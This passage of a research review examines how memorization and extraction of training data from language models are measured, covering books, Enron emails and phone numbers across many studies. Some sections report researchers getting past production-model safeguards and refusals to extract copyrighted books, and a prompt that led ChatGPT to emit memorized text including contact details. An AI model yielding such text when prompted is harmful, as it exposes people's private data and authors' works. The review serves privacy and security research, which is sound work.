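A model may also reproduce the right passage with a small change, which the usual test misses. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much the test misses by accepting any output within five token edits of the target, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token. There are far too many such outputs to add up all their probabilities, and a reliable estimate from sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage.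 They instead used a form of beam search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then added up the probabilities of the returned continuations that were close enough to the target. This sum can only be too low, since the search may have dropped some valid continuations, and it takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

They applied the four possible combinations to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the published training data of OLMo 2 32B. Under sampling, a target counted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

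| How the model picks tokens | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most lenient test finds about four times as much memorized text as the standard one. A more lenient test could also count more text that the model only guessed, so Cooper and colleagues ran the same tests on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles written after the model's training. The rates on those passages stayed close to zero.

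The edits are often trivial. Llama 2 70B had a 78% chance of producing one passage from F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* with an extra space after a dash. Some other passages had no chance of appearing exactly as printed, but a good chance of appearing with different spelling or punctuation. An exact-match test would report all of these as not memorized. That would be a strange result for a novel, though a single changed character matters a great deal in a phone number or a password.

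### Books in open-weight models

A model can store almost all of a text even if the average recovery rate over random passages is low. Cooper and colleagues studied 200 books and 14 *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them and read off the probabilities. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were recoverable from Llama 3.1 70B, but the model had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

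To find such cases, they moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, using the first half of each window as the prefix and the second half as the target. They then calculated *coverage*, the share of a book's characters that fall in at least one target the model had a 0.1% or greater probability of producing. Each character appears in a dozen or more overlapping targets, and only one of them has to meet that threshold for the character to count. Coverage is a more lenient measure than an ordinary success rate, so the two are not directly comparable.

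Coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 96%, and still 43% when the required probability was 50% per attempt. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, coverage was below 0.4% at a required probability of 1%. Most of the 200 books had coverage closer to that of *Sandman Slim*. Training on a book does not guarantee high coverage. Pythia 12B had also trained on Books3, but its coverage of *Harry Potter* at the 1% level was only 0.4%.

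A match in one of these books shows that the model stored the passage, but it may have learned the passage without training on the book. For example, the seven largest models all reproduced the same two parts of *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that appear on many websites.

These tests supply half the text of a book as prefixes to recover the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter* from almost no supplied text. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first six tokens of the novel, and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time. Each new prompt was the most recent text, up to 3,000 tokens, so it soon contained only what the model had written. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and the program then inserted the next chapter's heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity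 score of 0.992 out of 1. Six tokens and a set of chapter headings contain almost none of the information in a novel, so the text had to come from the weights.

The 0.1% threshold is cautious. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues lowered it to about one in a billion trillion, just above the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any original passage in a 2025 novel by the same author, Dan Brown. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, reaching the least probable passages by sampling would take several times the age of the universe. The 12.3% figure is therefore more relevant to copying in practice. The 68.5% figure is an estimate of what the model has stored, and it depends on how well one later novel represents unseen text by Brown.

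### When the cue is not a prefix

The prefix test suits models that write from left to right, but some models, such as Google's T5 family, learn to fill gaps in text. Carlini and colleagues tested T5 models by removing a random 15% of a passage's tokens and checking whether the model restored all of them. A T5 model with three billion weights succeeded on 3.5% of passages that occurred 100 times in its training data. A left-to-right model of about the same size completed 53.6% of passages repeated that often, though the models had different training data and the two tasks are not equally hard.

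Diffusion language models also fill gaps, and they can write long texts. They start from a sequence in which some or all tokens are blank, predict the blanks, keep some of the predictions and repeat until no blanks remain. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts discoverable memorization to these models. The tester takes a training passage, blanks out any set of positions and shows the model the rest. The passage is (n, p)-discoverable for that set if, with probability at least p, one or more of n attempts restores every blank correctly. The ordinary prefix test is the special case in which all the blanks come at the end.

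The number of steps a model takes to fill in blanks affects how often it reproduces the true text. Suppose the true text is "blue barometer", and the model gives "blue barometer" and "brass hook" a probability of one half each. If it fills both blanks in one step, it picks each word independently, so it gets both right a quarter of the time and produces "blue hook" equally often. If it fills one blank first and uses that word to predict the other, choosing "blue" makes "barometer" certain, and it gets both right half the time.

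Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that showing a model more correct tokens never makes it less likely to restore the others. If the order of filling is fixed, dividing the work into finer steps then never lowers the chance of an exact match. People would violate the assumption, as part-list cuing shows, but the diffusion model in their experiments behaved as predicted, with exact recovery becoming more common as the number of steps rose from a single step to one per token. A memorization rate for a diffusion model is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports the number of steps.

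They also compared a diffusion model with a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion weights. They trained both on the same data and then further on the Enron emails. Each prompt was the 100 tokens before one of 3,000 email addresses. For 213 of the addresses, the left-to-right model had at least an even chance of producing the address within 10,000 attempts. The diffusion model reached that level for 16 addresses when it filled in one token at a time, and for none when it filled in all the tokens at once.

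Luo and colleagues conclude that diffusion models memorize less personal information in this setting, and suggest that the training method may partly explain the gap. But the setting favours the left-to-right model, which was trained only to predict text from the words before it. The diffusion model was trained on passages with random gaps, so a long prefix followed only by blanks is less like its training inputs. Given encoding specificity, some of the missing addresses may be in its weights but need a different prompt. A fairer comparison would also test each model with the kind of cue used in its training.

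The problem of narrowing is worse when the prompt includes text on both sides of a gap, because the words after the gap often reveal what belongs in it. Luo and colleagues checked their measure against unseen text and found that the diffusion model restored Enron passages more readily. However, the unseen text came from the same 2007 spam collection that Hayes and colleagues used, so the two sets of emails again differed in more than whether the model had seen them. Luo and colleagues ran the extra training themselves, so they could have held out some of the Enron emails and tested the model on those.

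## Tests that prompt without access to the training data

Prompting with true prefixes requires access to the training data, which someone trying to extract unknown records from a model does not have. A test without that access resembles free recall, because the prompt gives the model hardly any information about a particular target, so a correct answer is unlikely to come from the prompt. The tester has other problems, such as recognizing training text when the model produces it and deciding how many attempts to make.

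### The definition

Nasr and colleagues use almost the same formula as for discoverable memorization. Let X be the training data and x a piece of text in it. Then:

x is extractably memorized if someone without access to X can construct a prompt p for which Gen(p) = x

In the true-prefix test, the training data determine p, so a single run with greedy decoding is enough to tell whether x is discoverable. Without access to the training data, an outsider can use any prompt they come up with as p. One success shows that x is extractable, but failures don't rule it out, because an untried prompt might work. A published extraction rate therefore applies only to a particular attack, including its method of choosing prompts and its number of attempts.

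The definition, read literally, also covers cases where someone who knows a passage asks the model to repeat it. Nasr and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by using five-token prompts and counting only matches of at least 50 tokens.

### Why earlier attacks found so little

An earlier attack on GPT-2 had confirmed only 600 memorized passages from a 40-gigabyte training set, while tests with true prefixes suggested that many models had memorized about 1% of their training data. The true prefix might be a vastly better cue than anything an outsider could write, or the attacks might already have produced a great deal of training text that nobody had identified. OpenAI had not published GPT-2's training data, so the researchers had checked outputs by hand on Google.

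Nasr and colleagues repeated an earlier attack on nine models whose training data anyone can download. They cut hundreds of millions of random five-token snippets from 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and had each model continue each snippet once. They used the training data only to check the outputs.

The check relies on a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. To find a phrase, a program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats with what remains. Searching a trillion positions this way takes only about 40 steps. An output counted as a success if it contained a run of 50 tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. Highly repetitive runs, such as blank space or lists of numbers, did not count.

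Each model generated a billion tokens. These are the results for five of the nine:

| Model | Share of output that matched | Distinct 50-token strings | Estimated total with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.160% | 365,479 | 2,107,541 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.220% | 591,475 | 3,564,957 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| RedPajama 7B | 1.438% | 2,899,995 | 11,329,930 |

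The prompts were no better than before, but the models produced hundreds of thousands or millions of matching strings. Nasr and colleagues concluded that most of the gap came from how outputs were checked.

The contrast with GPT-2's 600 passages is smaller than it looks, because the 50-token strings overlap. A 100-token passage contains 51 of them. Matches made up 0.22% of GPT-Neo 6B's output, or 2.2 million tokens, enough for at most 44,000 non-overlapping strings. The 591,475 strings must therefore come from far fewer passages, though still many more than anyone could have confirmed by hand.

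A match shows that the output is training text, but the model might have produced it from general knowledge. This seems to be rare for matches of 50 tokens. In a Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B completed only one of 5,000 passages from articles newer than its training data, and that passage contained text from the training data. But some long strings are easy to predict. Nasr and colleagues extracted alphabetical lists of countries from ChatGPT, which a model could probably write without storing any particular copy. A useful control would search the same outputs for matches in an equally large collection of text written after the model's training.

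### What each test misses

Carlini and colleagues had published true-prefix results for GPT-Neo 6B on passages from the Pile. Nasr and colleagues checked which of these passages also appeared in the several hundred billion tokens that the model generated from random snippets.

| | True prefix succeeded | True prefix failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random snippets succeeded | 1,799 | 618 | 2,417 |
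| Random snippets failed | 3,211 | 11,019 | 14,230 |
| Total | 5,010 | 11,637 | 16,647 |

Prompting with true prefixes recovered 5,010 passages. Prompting with random snippets recovered 1,799 of the same passages, or 36%, which is a large share for an attack that does not target specific passages. The tests together recovered 5,628 distinct passages, of which true prefixes missed 618, or 11%.

The 618 passages matter because researchers often treat discoverable memorization as an upper bound. Nasr and colleagues introduce it as an upper bound on all memorized data, and Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, describes it as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover. In this sample it was an upper bound only on the number of passages, since true prefixes recovered about twice as many. A developer who used the true-prefix test to decide which passages needed protection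 would have missed 618 that an outsider could obtain.

Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused these misses. A true prefix gets only one greedy attempt, while random prompting gives the model many chances to produce the same passage. Repetition may also contribute. If a passage follows different text in different documents, the tester may have picked a prefix that the model usually continues with something else. The snippet also need not be what triggers the passage. As the model keeps writing, it may generate the lead-in to a stored passage, which then serves as the prefix.

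Random snippets missed 3,211 passages that the model could complete, so an extraction run gives only a lower bound on what the model has memorized. The 11,019 passages that neither test recovered may include more. Ecologists use a method for counting fish that can give a rough estimate of how many. They catch and mark N fish, release them, and later catch K fish, of which L have marks. The lake then holds about N × K / L fish. If the passages recovered by true prefixes are the marked fish and those recovered by random snippets are the second catch, the table gives 5,010 × 2,417 / 1,799, or about 6,730 memorized passages, which is about 1,100 more than the two tests found together.

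This estimate is probably too low. The formula assumes that all passages are equally easy to recover, but passages that are easy for one test tend to be easy for the other. This makes L larger, and the estimate smaller, than they would be if the tests succeeded independently.

### Why 30% is not the rate for the whole corpus

Prompting with true prefixes recovered 30% of the passages in the table. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the same model, but not GPT-2, could complete at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. The 30% is much higher because the true-prefix results came from Carlini and colleagues' repetition-heavy sample. Nasr and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at their figure of 16,647.

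To build that sample, Carlini and colleagues sorted passages of each length into bands by how often they occur in the Pile, then drew 1,000 from each band. The band of passages that occur 724 to 861 times therefore makes up as much of the sample as the band of those that occur six to eight times, although such frequently repeated passages are much rarer. The 33% success rate with 50 tokens of prefix comes from this sample and is close to the 30% in the table.

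The mix of passages in a sample can greatly change the measured completion rate. Suppose a model completes 60% of heavily repeated passages and 0.5% of all others. It would complete about 30% of a sample with equal numbers of each, but only about 1.1% of a corpus in which heavily repeated passages make up 1%.

The figures of 36% and 11% also depend on the sample. Nasr and colleagues found that both tests recover repeated passages more easily. For a passage that occurs only once, random snippets would probably do worse than 36%, because they don't steer the model towards that one document among millions.

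### The count depends on the number of attempts

In an extraction run, every memorized string has its own probability q of appearing in a single attempt. The expected number of distinct strings after n attempts is the sum of their chances of appearing at least once:

expected number found = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ]

Strings with a high q appear early and then repeat, while strings with a low q take much longer to appear. A small number of attempts can therefore rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A has memorized 1,000 strings, each with a probability of one in 10,000 per attempt, and model B has memorized 10,000 strings, each with a probability of one in a million. After 10,000 attempts, A would produce about 632 of its strings and B only about 100. After a million attempts, A would produce practically all 1,000 and B about 6,320.

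Nasr and colleagues saw such a reversal. After a billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B had produced more distinct strings than GPT-Neo 6B, as the earlier table shows. With much more output, Pythia produced new strings less often, and GPT-Neo overtook it. The counts were still growing almost in proportion to the output after several hundred billion tokens.

They estimated where the growth would end using the *Good–Turing estimator*, which uses the strings seen so far to predict how likely the next match is to be new. The fish formula was unreliable here because some strings appear far more often than others. In the estimator's simplest form, the probability is the number of strings seen exactly once divided by the number of matches so far. If 300 strings have appeared only once in 1,000 matches, the next match has about a 30% chance of being new. Repeating the calculation many times simulates a longer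 run.

The estimate based on a billion tokens was much too low. It gave about 3.6 million strings for GPT-Neo 6B, but the model produced more than 30 million when Nasr and colleagues generated 500 times as much text. The "estimated total" column in the earlier table is therefore best read as a minimum.

The count also depends on the text available for checking. For models with unpublished training data, Nasr and colleagues compared outputs with nine terabytes of text from four public collections. With only 200 gigabytes, they would have found less than a fifth of the matches from ChatGPT. When they searched the web by hand for 494 ChatGPT outputs, they found 150, but the full nine terabytes contained only 70. Comparisons between such models are therefore uncertain. Mistral 7B had a match rate more than seven times that of Falcon 7B, but some of the difference may exist only because the collected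 text resembled Mistral's training data more closely.

The newer definition from Cooper and colleagues makes results easier to compare because testers have to state how many attempts they allow. But it permits true prefixes as prompts. The 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that Cooper and colleagues call extractable is what someone could recover by prompting with the book's own text, so the figure doesn't measure how much an outsider, in Nasr and colleagues' sense, could recover.

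### A chat model that seemed to reveal almost nothing

Nasr and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT in 2023 that OpenAI had further trained to be a helpful assistant. When they adapted the random-snippet attack to this model, only 0.02% of its output matched known text, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model not built for conversation. The further training seemed to have nearly eliminated memorized output.

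A different kind of prompt then led the chat model to produce more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages, for $200 in fees. The longest had over 4,000 characters, and some passages contained people's contact details. The text was already in the weights, and the low rate had measured only how the model responded to one kind of prompt.

The true-prefix test would not have found most of this text either. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages and prompted the chat model with everything except the last 50 tokens. It completed 3.5% of them exactly and came close on another 4%, although it had already produced every one of them. The instruct model completed 75% exactly. Because the passages all came from successful extraction, the 3.5% figure does not estimate how much of the model's memorized text is discoverable. It does show that the true-prefix test, which is supposed to give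 an upper bound, can miss nearly all the text an attack has extracted.

Encoding specificity suggests that the chat format is one reason. Chat software places the user's text inside a message, and the model begins a reply instead of continuing that text, so even a word-for-word prefix is a different cue from the one in training. Chat training may also have taught the model to decline such requests, and these results do not show how much each factor contributed.

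### Books from production models

Later evidence comes from four *production models*, which are models that companies offer to the public with safeguards in place. In experiments from August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, supplied only a book's opening words and measured how much of the rest they could recover. They counted only nearly word-for-word passages that contained at least 100 matching words and came in the right order. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

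| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The figures are not a ranking of the models by risk, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. Ahmed and colleagues also had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of three more books, including *1984*, but most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less.

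A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and extraction ended when the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The refusal does not show that the remaining chapters are missing from the weights. Ahmed and colleagues were able to extract other memorized text by starting from the openings of later chapters.

A novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training had ended, served as a control. None of the models could continue its opening, which supports the view that the long matches came from memory. But a model's failure to continue a book doesn't show that the book was absent from its training data, since the models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a widely used training collection.

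The experiment falls between the two definitions. The prompt is a true prefix because it is the opening of the book, but anyone can look it up without having the training data. An outsider can therefore run this test on a published novel but not on a private email. The opening words, like the six tokens given to Llama 3.1 70B, are far too few to account for a recovery of 70% or more.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports similarly high figures for production models, but on weaker evidence. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books, then prompted them with plot summaries of others. By its measure, the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measure is invalid because it counts matches as short as five words, such as "two cups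 on the table".

Repeated attempts make this problem worse. The researchers generated 100 outputs for each excerpt and compared every output with the entire book. For a book of 300 excerpts, that is 30,000 outputs, or about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Extra attempts mostly reveal more memorized text when a match must be at least 50 tokens long, but they also produce more coincidental matches when the threshold is five words. The study didn't use an unseen book as a control, so nobody can tell how many of its matches are coincidences.

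Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. They are good evidence that the models had memorized parts of some books. The figure of 85–90% is much less reliable, partly because short matches can occur by chance. The plot summaries also often contained exact phrases from the books, and the researchers' method of removing copied phrases did not remove overlaps of fewer than five words.

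## Prompts that contain part of the answer

Prompts in tests for personal data are even more likely to contain part of the answer than the plot summaries in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* are. An email address often contains its owner's name, and a tester who wants a particular person's address has to put that name in the prompt.

### Recovering an address from its context or from a name

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) distinguished memorization from association in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* A model has *memorized* an email address if some text from the training data makes it produce the address. It can *associate* the address with its owner if someone without the training data can obtain it with a prompt, usually one containing the owner's name. A model that can only memorize may leak addresses at random, but it is of little use to someone who is looking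 for a particular person's address and knows the name but not the text that came before the address.

The tests covered three GPT-Neo models and used 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails. The pairs exclude addresses at Enron itself, because these followed an obvious pattern that a model could apply to any name. The table gives results for the largest model, with 2.7 billion weights. The *domain* is the part of an address after the @ sign, and the *local part* is the part before it.

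| Prompt | Correct addresses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 tokens before the address | 177 | 5.47% |
| The 200 tokens before the address | 285 | 8.80% |
| "the email address of", then the name and "is" | 1 | 0.03% |
| The name in an imitation of a forwarded email's header | 40 | 1.24% |
| The name and the domain | 381 | 11.77% |
| The name and five other people's addresses at the same domain | 1,200 | 37.06% |

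The two highest rates are the weakest evidence of memory. Huang and colleagues wrote a simple program that received the same information and guessed the part of the address before the @ from common patterns, such as an initial followed by a surname. It beat this model both times, getting 15.75% right with the name and domain and 46.85% with five examples. Like Tulving and Pearlstone's norms, the program estimates how often guessing alone gives the right answer.

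The number of times each address occurred in the data also suggests that the model was mostly guessing once it had the domain. Half of all the addresses occurred six times or fewer. The addresses the model recovered from context had a median of 27 to 30 occurrences, depending on the length of the prompt, while those it recovered with the domain in the prompt had a median of seven to nine. Repetition makes a text easier to memorize but does little to help a guess from a naming pattern, so correctly guessed addresses should tend to have fewer occurrences than memorized ones.

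Huang and colleagues also tried the header prompt on an equal number of Enron addresses that were absent from the training data. The success rate was 0.19%, compared with 1.24% (40 successes) for addresses in the training data. If the two sets were otherwise alike, about 34 of those 40 successes depended on the model having seen the address.

But Huang and colleagues took the wording of the header prompt from the training data, so it is not really an outsider's prompt. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with a model of 20 billion weights and recovered 109 of 3,294 addresses. For 40 of the 109, the training data contained the whole prompt followed by the address, word for word. In those cases the testers had in effect supplied a true prefix, though they appeared to be asking about a name.

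### Calculating the overlap

Luo and colleagues (the group that studied personal data, not the one that compared diffusion models) tried to measure how much of the target a prompt gives away. They convert the prompt and the target to lower case, remove everything except letters and digits, and find the longest unbroken run of characters that the two share. The cue overlap is the length of that run divided by the length of the target:

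c(target, prompt) = length of longest shared run / length of target

For an email address, they calculate this separately for the local part and the domain, after removing endings such as ".com". They then average the two, weighted by length:

c(email) = (local length × c(local) + domain length × c(domain)) / (local length + domain length)

Suppose the prompt is "The email of Marta Lindqvist is" and the target is m.lindqvist@fernhill.example. The prompt becomes "theemailofmartalindqvistis". The local part becomes "mlindqvist", which has ten characters. The longest run it shares with the prompt is "lindqvist", which has nine. The domain becomes "fernhill", which has eight characters. Its longest shared run is "il", which has two and happens to occur in "email". The overlap is therefore (9 + 2) / (10 + 8), or 0.61.

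The same prompt gives these values for other invented addresses:

| Target | Local part | Domain | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| marta.lindqvist@gmail.com | 14 of 14 | 4 of 5 | 0.95 |
| marta.lindqvist84@gmail.com | 14 of 16 | 4 of 5 | 0.86 |
| lindqvist.marta@gmail.com | 9 of 14 | 4 of 5 | 0.68 |
| m.lindqvist@fernhill.example | 9 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0.61 |
| bluebarometer@fernhill.example | 2 of 13 | 2 of 8 | 0.19 |

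Gmail addresses score high partly because the word "email" in the question contains "mail". For phone numbers, Luo and colleagues keep only the digits of the prompt and the target, then use the first formula.

They then choose a threshold τ and calculate the hit rate only for targets whose overlap is below it:

HR(τ) = recovered targets with c < τ / all targets with c < τ

They call success under a low threshold *cue-resistant memorization* and consider it necessary for a valid claim that a model has memorized personal data.

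### Results in 32 languages

Luo and colleagues tested three models trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages in many languages. They took about 48,750 examples from it in 32 languages, each with a person's name, an email address and a phone number. In the prefix test, they gave each model the 100 tokens before each address or number and used greedy decoding.

| Model | Target | Recovered | Rate | Mean overlap when recovered | Mean overlap when missed |
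|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT3, 13 billion weights | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT3, 13 billion weights | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| mGPT3, 1.3 billion weights | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| mGPT3, 1.3 billion weights | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| mGPT2, 560 million weights | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT2, 560 million weights | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

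With the threshold at 0.5, the hit rate for emails was close to zero in every language. Luo and colleagues read through the recovered phone numbers and found that many of the prompts already contained most of the digits. In a typical case, the prompt included a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits.

There were a few exceptions, which their main text doesn't mention. Their appendix lists the average overlap for each language, and where a language has only one hit, the average is that hit's overlap. The largest model recovered an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. In a ten-digit number, an overlap of 0.20 means that the prompt contained no more than two consecutive digits of the answer. The chance of guessing the other eight at random is one in 100 million, so the model had very probably stored that number. Such cases were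 rare, however, among the 118 recovered phone numbers.

When the prompt gave only a person's name, or the name and phone number, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, a rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and across the three models Gmail's share was about 80%. The part of the Gmail addresses before the @ overlapped almost completely with the names. In languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the models succeeded only when the prompt gave the name in Latin letters. The largest model also produced 12 phone numbers, all in Russian, when the prompt included an email address that contained the phone number's digits.

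### Why high overlap does not prove a guess

These results are consistent with the models guessing, but they don't establish it. In the first section's example, the prompt supplied all the letters of marta.lindqvist84@fernhill.example but not the 84. The overlap is 22 of 24 characters, or 0.92, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude this address even if the model had stored the 84. Excluding high-overlap targets therefore also excludes memorized targets whose prompts happen to resemble them.

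The restriction also favours easy targets over hard ones. Suppose a model has stored 15 bits about each of two email addresses. Given the prompt, identifying the first takes 18 more bits because it is based on the owner's name, while identifying the second takes 60 because it is an arbitrary nickname. The stored information leaves the model 3 bits short of the first address and 45 bits short of the second, so it will probably produce only the first within a few attempts, although it has stored the same amount about both. A model can therefore have stored a good deal even if its hit rate falls sharply at low overlap.

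To answer this objection, a tester has to compare seen and unseen targets that have the same overlap. Luo and colleagues did this with 16,826 further examples, checking that none of the email addresses had appeared in the training data. Seen and unseen addresses had almost the same hit rates at every threshold, whether the prompts were prefixes or names. The average log-probability of the target also rose with overlap in much the same way for both groups. If the model had stored 15 bits about a typical address, the seen addresses would have been clearly more probable. This comparison supports their conclusion much better than the low-overlap hit rates do.

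The comparison does not rule out some memorization. Averages can hide a small number of strongly memorized addresses. If the true hit rate was about 1.08% in both groups, sampling error alone could mask a difference of nearly 0.2 percentage points, or some 90 of the 527 recovered emails. The comparison also assumes that the models trained on the sampled pages. If they trained on only part of mC4, many of the addresses counted as seen were not in their training data either, which would make the two curves more similar.

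In Huang and colleagues' control, by contrast, the model recovered seen addresses more than six times as often as unseen ones when given the header prompt. Repetition may explain the difference, since the Enron addresses occurred 26 times each on average and Luo and colleagues did not select for repeated addresses. Guessing from cues in the prompt may account for nearly all recoveries of ordinary web contacts but a much smaller share of recoveries of frequently repeated addresses.

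### Cues that share no characters with the answer

The overlap formula can also underestimate how much of the answer a prompt supplies. A model can infer from "International Business Machines" in a prompt that the domain is probably "ibm", but the longest run of characters the two share is one letter, so the domain scores one third. The address lindqvist.marta@gmail.com scores 0.68 in the table above, although the prompt contained both names in full, in the opposite order. A name in Cyrillic can suggest the spelling of an address in Latin letters even when the overlap is zero. This may explain how the largest model recovered one Belarusian email address that had no overlap with its prompt.

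Phone numbers have cues of this kind too, because a street address can indicate the area code. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, found that models reproduced the area code about five times as often as the full number. A hit at low overlap also needs a control, because the prompt may still have helped the model.

Luo and colleagues' sampling method also affects the averages. When a page contained several people's names, they kept it only if one name clearly belonged to the email address, for example because it matched the part before the @. This avoids pairing an address with the wrong person, but it also favours addresses that a model can guess from a name and removes some of the unusual ones, for which a correct answer would have been good evidence of storage.

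### Poor cues can hide stored numbers

Removing the cues that give an answer away may also remove the ones that trigger recall. If encoding specificity (the principle that recall works best when the cue matches the context of learning) holds for models, a bare question about a person is a poor cue for a number that appeared in an email signature in the training data. This matters more for the tests that used names than for the prefix test, where even a low-overlap prompt is the text that preceded the target in training.

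In *PII-Compass*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) improved the cue without giving the answer. They asked GPT-J, a model with six billion weights trained on the Pile, for the phone numbers of 1,952 people in the Enron emails. Six simple questions containing the person's name each recovered at most 0.15% of the numbers, while the true prefixes recovered up to about 6%. When they put a different person's true prefix in front of the question, the best combination recovered 18 numbers (0.92%) with one attempt per person.

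The added text came from somebody else's email, so it could not normally contain the target number, though it might contain the first digits if the two people worked in the same office. Even if it gave away all but the last four digits, one guess per person would find on average about 0.2 correct numbers among 1,952 people. Nakka and colleagues picked the best of 768 combinations of prefix and question, but the best of 768 such sets of guesses would rarely contain more than three or four correct numbers. Unless many of these people shared a number, the model had stored most of the 18, and the plain questions had not elicited them.

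The headline figure, 6.86% after 2,308 attempts per person, is less convincing. If only four digits are unknown, 2,308 different guesses would cover almost a quarter of the 10,000 possibilities.

A model can also use both storage and pattern knowledge to produce an address, which makes it hard to attribute a recovered address to either one. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 XL further on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted Enron email addresses, once each. Their prompts were ten-token snippets of random web text, with no information about any target. Some addresses did not appear in the output right after the model trained on them, but appeared after it trained on later text.

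Borkar and colleagues identified 177 of these delayed cases. When they removed the later text that contained similar names and repeated that stage of training, only ten of the addresses still appeared. The later text may have strengthened a weak trace of each address, or it may have taught the model which names and formats to combine, so that it produced a real address without having stored it. Counting the equally plausible addresses the model produced that were in no training document would help to decide between these explanations. In either case, the same prompts can fail to extract an address from one version of a model and succeed with the next.

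### How many real phone numbers would chance produce?

Luo and colleagues also used prompts with no personal cue, such as "Please list some phone numbers" followed by a country code. In each language, they sampled 20,000 continuations for phone numbers and 20,000 for emails. The largest model generated 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. They describe this as negligible because the real phone numbers were only 0.28% of those generated. That percentage implies that the model generated about 740,000 phone numbers.

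A low percentage is not much comfort if the model had stored all 2,074. On the other hand, some invented numbers will be real by accident. If the model picked at random from all the possible numbers in a country, the expected count would be:

expected chance matches = numbers generated × real numbers on the list / possible numbers

The result depends heavily on how long a list the tester checks the output against. Suppose the 740,000 numbers were split evenly among the languages, about 23,000 each, and every country had 100 million possible numbers, as Denmark does with its eight-digit numbers.

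| Real numbers on the list, per language | Chance matches per language | Chance matches in 32 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.35 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 23 | 740 |
| 1,000,000 | 230 | 7,400 |

If the list had 1,500 entries per language, about the size of the prefix test's sample, nearly all of the 2,074 matches would have to come from memory. But they could all be due to chance if the list were drawn from the whole of a large web collection. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports 70.2 million apparent phone numbers in RedPajama, another training collection, though some are repeats or other strings of digits. Chance matches would be rarer with longer phone numbers and more common if the model tends to produce real area codes.

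Real numbers made up 0.77% of the output of the model with 560 million weights, 0.23% for the one with 1.3 billion and 0.28% for the largest. Stored numbers should become more common as models grow, as the prefix hits did, so the lack of an upward trend hints that the matches were due to chance. But the smallest model produced only 16 matches, which is too few to rely on.

Luo and colleagues point out that they had recovered none of the 2,074 numbers from prefixes or names. We can learn little from this, because the prefix test covered a small sample of the numbers in mC4, and the model recovered only 118 of them. A better check would be to replace the last two digits of every generated number at random and search the list again. Chance matches would be about as frequent as before, but most matches from stored numbers would disappear. The check could give wrong results where a company owns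 a whole block of consecutive numbers, but it needs no further training or new model output.

### Higher rates in other studies

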